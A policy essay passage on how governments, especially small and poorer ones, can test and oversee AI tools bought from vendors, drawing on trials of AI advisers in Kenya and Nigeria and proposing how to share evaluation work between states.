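Local tests and audits have repeatedly found faults that the developers' own figures did not show. But general models improve quickly, and a fault that a ministry finds in March may be gone by September, when the vendor switches to a new model. A ministry that trains testers may therefore be preparing for a problem that is disappearing.

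Progress has been uneven, though. In the World Bank's test on public services, four leading models did better on countries where English is the main official language, even after the researchers adjusted for income. Even a better model can't account for a clinic losing its laboratory technician last month unless someone records it. And a ministry can only find out whether a new model needs less checking by testing it.

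Better models reduce the amount of testing that is worthwhile. Suppose a local test costs $8,900, as it did for the symptom checker, and an undetected bad tool does $100,000 of harm. If the test catches every bad tool, it is worth its cost when more than about 9 percent of tools are bad. If 30 percent are bad, each test prevents $30,000 of harm on average. If only 5 percent are, it prevents $5,000, and the ministry would do better to skip it. As models improve, a ministry could reasonably stop testing programs that draft letters and concentrate on tools that can injure someone.

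More capable systems can also do more damage. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions without continuous supervision, might cancel a patient's appointment if it misunderstands her, whereas a chatbot would give her bad advice. According to the World Bank, agents require the most from governments, including rules for what they may do and records of what they did.

### Judges who do not sell the tool

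Even people with nothing to sell tend to report success when they can decide afterwards what to measure. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart disease trials, in which the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 percent before researchers had to register their trials in advance to 8 percent afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that fall. A vendor testing its own chatbot can also choose its measures afterwards, and it has a stronger motive to pick flattering ones.

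A university or an international body could judge the tool instead. That fully answers this premise, because the judge only has to be independent of the vendor. An outsider can even be more independent than the ministry's own tester, whose boss may have promised the chatbot to the public.

Finding an outsider who will do the job is difficult. AI safety institutes concentrate on the most advanced models, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that their mandates do not cover tools already in use. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation's procedures for managing AI but does not assess how a particular tool behaves, and an official who sees the certificate in a bid has to know that. A university may want a year and a publishable question when the ministry has only a month. A government can borrow independent evaluators for its most important tools, but it needs someone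 who knows when to ask them and what their answer covers.

### Choosing an adviser

Suppose two consultants offer to test the symptom checker. One charges $4,000 to run 200 ordinary consultations, and the other charges $12,000 to run 200 emergencies and 300 milder cases in two languages. If 2 percent of users have an emergency, the cheaper test will include about four emergencies, too few to show how often the chatbot misses them. An official who does not know this will probably choose the cheaper test. A ministry that cannot judge its vendor may therefore be unable to judge a consultant either.

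AI auditing still has few of the safeguards that let people hire surgeons without knowing any surgery, such as licences, reputations and hospital liability. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey of the field in which only 37 percent of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. If licences and track records develop, officials will need less knowledge to choose auditors well.

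Officials also remain answerable for the result when they outsource. The World Bank writes that outsourcing "shifts the locus of responsibility, but it does not eliminate it". The Bank wants a government to have its own staff who can specify and evaluate an AI system before it is deployed. In a small ministry, one well-trained person and a helpful colleague might be able to do this.

### An AI adviser for the official

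Officials can now also give a leading AI model the vendor's test report and ask what is missing. They would probably learn that the report has a single score and omits how many of the cases were emergencies. That is most of what the ministry would have paid a consultant to point out, and it would cost almost nothing.

A trial with small businesses in Kenya is a useful test of whether such advice can make up for a lack of expertise. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 that business owners could consult through WhatsApp. They recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements and gave a randomly chosen half access to the assistant and the other half a business training guide. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The trial ran from May to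 November 2023, and 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

The final journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those doing well may have done more than 15 percent better.

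Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions and had to choose among them. Weaker owners were especially likely to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices and advertising more. Stronger owners found changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent.

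The trial measured results for only two months, and Otis and colleagues' explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. Still, an official could easily have the same difficulty. A chatbot might list twenty concerns about the vendor's report, including the missing emergencies and the lack of an ethics statement. An official who understands testing would press the vendor about the emergencies, while one who does not might be satisfied with an ethics statement.

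GPT-4 is now an old model, and the results of newer trials are more complicated. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. About half worked with a language model that checked their notes and cost about 4 cents per patient. Michigan Public (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o and quotes a clinician who said that, without the tool, she would have sent home a child who needed a specialist.

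Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2 percent of those officers' patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but chance could explain either result.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert. They rated its advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 percent of the cases, but officers followed it fully in only about 20 percent. The reviewers thought the officers' response to the advice was justified in only 28 percent. This is the best evidence for relying on an AI adviser, because the officers were wrong far more often than the model was. If officials judge advice as poorly as these officers did,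 their checking could make decisions worse.

In the Nigerian clinics that Abaluck and colleagues studied, the AI advice was less reliable than in Kenya, and health workers filtered out little of the bad advice, although the researchers had trained them to treat it as possibly flawed. The two results are hard to compare because the Kenyan reviewers judged the advice without meeting the patients. In Nigeria, that method gave more favourable ratings than judging the advice after meeting the patients.

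An official cannot safely follow an AI adviser by default without knowing how good its advice is on the questions the ministry asks. The ministry could find out by planting five faults in an invented test report and counting how many the model identifies. Choosing the faults takes expertise, but a shared team could provide it and run the check on each new model for all its members.

More trials with small businesses are under way. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered one that runs until the end of 2027 with 332 owners in Kampala, half of whom received an AI mentor. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, is testing voice-based training and an AI voice chatbot with 1,200 owners in Tanzania. These trials may show whether newer models still help stronger owners more than weaker ones, but the participants are not officials and do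 not have to evaluate vendors.

It also matters who supplies the adviser, because an official who uses a company's model to assess that company's chatbot is relying on the seller again. If the model comes from a competitor, its supplier may have the opposite interest. Comparing answers from both models is easy, although models trained on similar material may overlook the same fault.

An international body could supply a more neutral adviser. The World Bank has built one called AVA, which answers questions from more than 4,000 of the Bank's reports, cites the page and declines questions that the reports cannot answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 2,200 people in 116 countries for five months and linked sustained use to savings of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week. Most of the researchers work for the Bank, and the users estimated the savings themselves.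 The 2,259 registered users asked 3,797 questions, fewer than two each, so the savings probably apply to a minority who kept using AVA. Saving time also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. The Bank does not sell symptom checkers, but it lends governments money for digital projects, and AVA's answers will tend to reflect the Bank's views about them because they draw only on its reports.

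AI may be most useful to officials who already know the subject. The World Bank describes a British trial in which technical staff in the public sector saved an average of 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants. In another trial, more than 20,000 civil servants saved 26 minutes a day with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The tools differed, so expertise may explain only part of the gap. But the Bank recommends starting with existing digital teams because they are better at recognising output they should not trust. An AI adviser could reduce the number of testers a government needs by letting one good tester cover more tools.

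### Other uses for a scarce graduate

A tester's salary of $9,000 a year is a weak reason not to hire one. The loss of that person's skills to other work may matter more. A country with few statisticians also needs them to track epidemics, run the census and train new statisticians. Moving an epidemiologist from disease surveillance to chatbot testing could easily do more harm than good.

Many of these graduates may otherwise leave the country. Okolo and Raji describe how large technology companies in richer countries use higher salaries and better resources to attract AI specialists. They cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, but it covers elite researchers worldwide, and ministries rarely need such people to judge a tool. An epidemiologist who is good at statistics would usually judge it better than someone who designs models.

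Testing also need not be a full-time job, since four tools a year take 80 days of specialist work, a little over a third of a working year. The epidemiologist could spend the rest of the year on epidemics. The skills also overlap, because someone who can find the weakness in a chatbot trial can often find it in a drug trial. In a country with only one epidemiologist, though, 80 days is a lot to lose, and the government should borrow a tester instead. The fourth premise therefore holds for most countries, but probably not for the smallest.

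### Money, institutions or skill

A government could employ excellent testers and still use bad tools if a lack of expertise is not its main problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that poorer countries lack AI evaluation mainly because of funding, and that people learn to evaluate AI once someone requires evaluations and pays for them. American securities law created the modern financial audit industry almost from nothing in the 1930s, and lenders' environmental rules created a profession of environmental assessors in developing countries. By contrast, Brazil's national AI plan sets aside less than 0.5% of its roughly $4.25 billion for oversight and governance, or at most about $21 million.

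Eticas carried out each of its evaluations in these countries because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. That fits the theory, but an organisation that works for clients will mostly see evaluations that someone has paid for. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also explain that their evaluations are cheap because they learned where to look from several hundred earlier ones, which suggests that skill matters too, at least at first. New money would initially go to the few firms with such experience, mostly in rich countries, and a ministry could end up with a good report but no better-trained staff. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to avoid this by building up evaluators in the regions where the tools are used.

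They also describe weak institutions as the hardest constraint they have encountered. A landslide warning is useful only if someone can take it to the village and move people to safety. In several evaluations, their most important findings concerned the staff, data and procedures around the tool rather than the model. Their audits of the child-welfare score and of a program that matched job seekers with vacancies had funding and skilled auditors, but the findings have not been published.

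Rich places can have the same problem. A New York City law requires a yearly bias audit of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers it covers published one, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The World Bank (2026), announcing its report on AI in August, listed skills and institutional quality as separate gaps that governments need to close.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose 60 government agencies are each about to buy or renew an AI tool. Researchers randomly give 20 a budget for testing and 20 a trained tester with no extra money, and leave the other 20 as they are. They then record how many agencies run a sound test, and whether those that get a bad result change or drop the tool within six months.

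| If the main limit is | Agencies with a budget | Agencies with a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy sound tests and act on them | Run few tests, because they cannot pay nurses and doctors to help |
| Skill | Buy weak tests or leave the money unspent | Run sound tests and act on them |
| Institutions | Buy sound tests and ignore bad results | Run sound tests and ignore bad results |

An experiment with sixty agencies would detect only large differences. Agencies may also face several limits at once, and one with neither money nor skill might need both before anything changed, so a larger experiment should include a fourth group that receives both. Existing records could also help identify what an agency lacks. An unspent evaluation budget suggests a shortage of skill or of permission to spend, while a testing post that stays empty at a competitive salary suggests a shortage of skilled people.

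Before hiring a tester, a ministry can check whether it has acted on critical reports in the past. If nobody can remember when it last changed or cancelled a purchase because of one, it should first give a named official the power to stop a contract.

### Dividing the work in two states

Governments should generally keep tasks that come up often and depend on local knowledge, such as writing questions the way patients ask them. They can share specialist tasks that are similar everywhere, such as choosing a sample size, and buy services they rarely need or products that companies make much more cheaply. They should always keep the power to reject a tool.

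| Task | Island of 100,000 people | Country of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to buy, suspend or end a tool | In-house | In-house |
| Keep a list of tools in use | In-house | In-house, in every ministry |
| Write local test cases | In-house, with a shared method | In-house |
| Design tests and analyse results | Shared | In-house |
| Draft contract terms | Shared | In-house, with clauses exchanged with neighbours |
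| Audit a high-risk tool | Shared | In-house, or bought if the state built the tool |
| Adapt a model to a local language | Shared with others who speak it, or bought | In-house |
| Respond to cyberattacks | Shared | In-house, with warnings shared |
| Fight a contract dispute in court | Bought | Bought if it needs foreign lawyers |
| Supply general models and cloud services | Bought | Bought |

The island's five IT staff each work 220 days a year, or 1,100 days in total. Keeping email, networks and the tax system running takes 1,000 of those days, which leaves 100 for AI tools. Each new tool takes 15 days of local work, such as organising the nurses who write test cases and checking the monthly figures. It also takes 20 days of specialist work to design the test, analyse the results and settle the contract. Maintaining the list of tools and working with other governments takes another 20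 days a year.

If the island judges four tools a year, the local work and the list take 80 days, which the staff can manage. Doing the specialist work as well would bring the total to 160 days, so the island should leave that work to a shared team. If no such team exists, it should buy fewer tools. Two tools a year would take 90 days if someone on the staff already had the training. In the year when someone took the 25-day course, the island could manage only one tool.

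The island still needs an official, not necessarily from the IT staff, who can read the shared team's report and explain it to the cabinet. For a health tool, a senior nurse who understands why 20 emergencies are too few for a test would be a good choice. A deputy should also know the procedure, and the shared team could keep a sealed copy of the test cases in case both leave.

The country of 50 million can afford much more. Twelve evaluators at $30,000 a year each, including office costs, would cost it $360,000 a year, less than one cent per inhabitant. One evaluator at the same price would cost the island 30 cents per inhabitant. The larger country also has more tools to evaluate, so its evaluators would get enough practice to become good at the work.

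Its AI institute could house the evaluators, but the institute may end up building systems itself, since researchers usually prefer building them to testing other people's and politicians like to announce a national model. If it builds the health ministry's chatbot, it becomes the seller, and the second premise applies to it as much as to a foreign company. The evaluators would need their own budget and a director who is not responsible for the institute's products. For a tool that decides who receives welfare payments, the government should also pay an outside auditor and commit in advance to publishing the audit.

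The World Bank expects few ministries to have the staff to build complex models themselves, and suggests working with research institutes. The ministry would still set the objectives and test the result on its own tasks. In the invented country, the health ministry therefore needs its own tester even if the institute has twelve, because institute staff will not notice that a clinic form has changed. The tax and welfare ministries probably need one too.

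Large countries can also gain from sharing. Estonia, Finland and Iceland jointly own and operate X-Road, software that lets government databases exchange records, although each could presumably have paid for its own. The country of 50 million could share test cases with neighbours that speak the same languages and lend the island an evaluator for two months a year. The island would get help from someone who tests tools every week, and the evaluator would learn how a tool performs in clinics with only one nurse.
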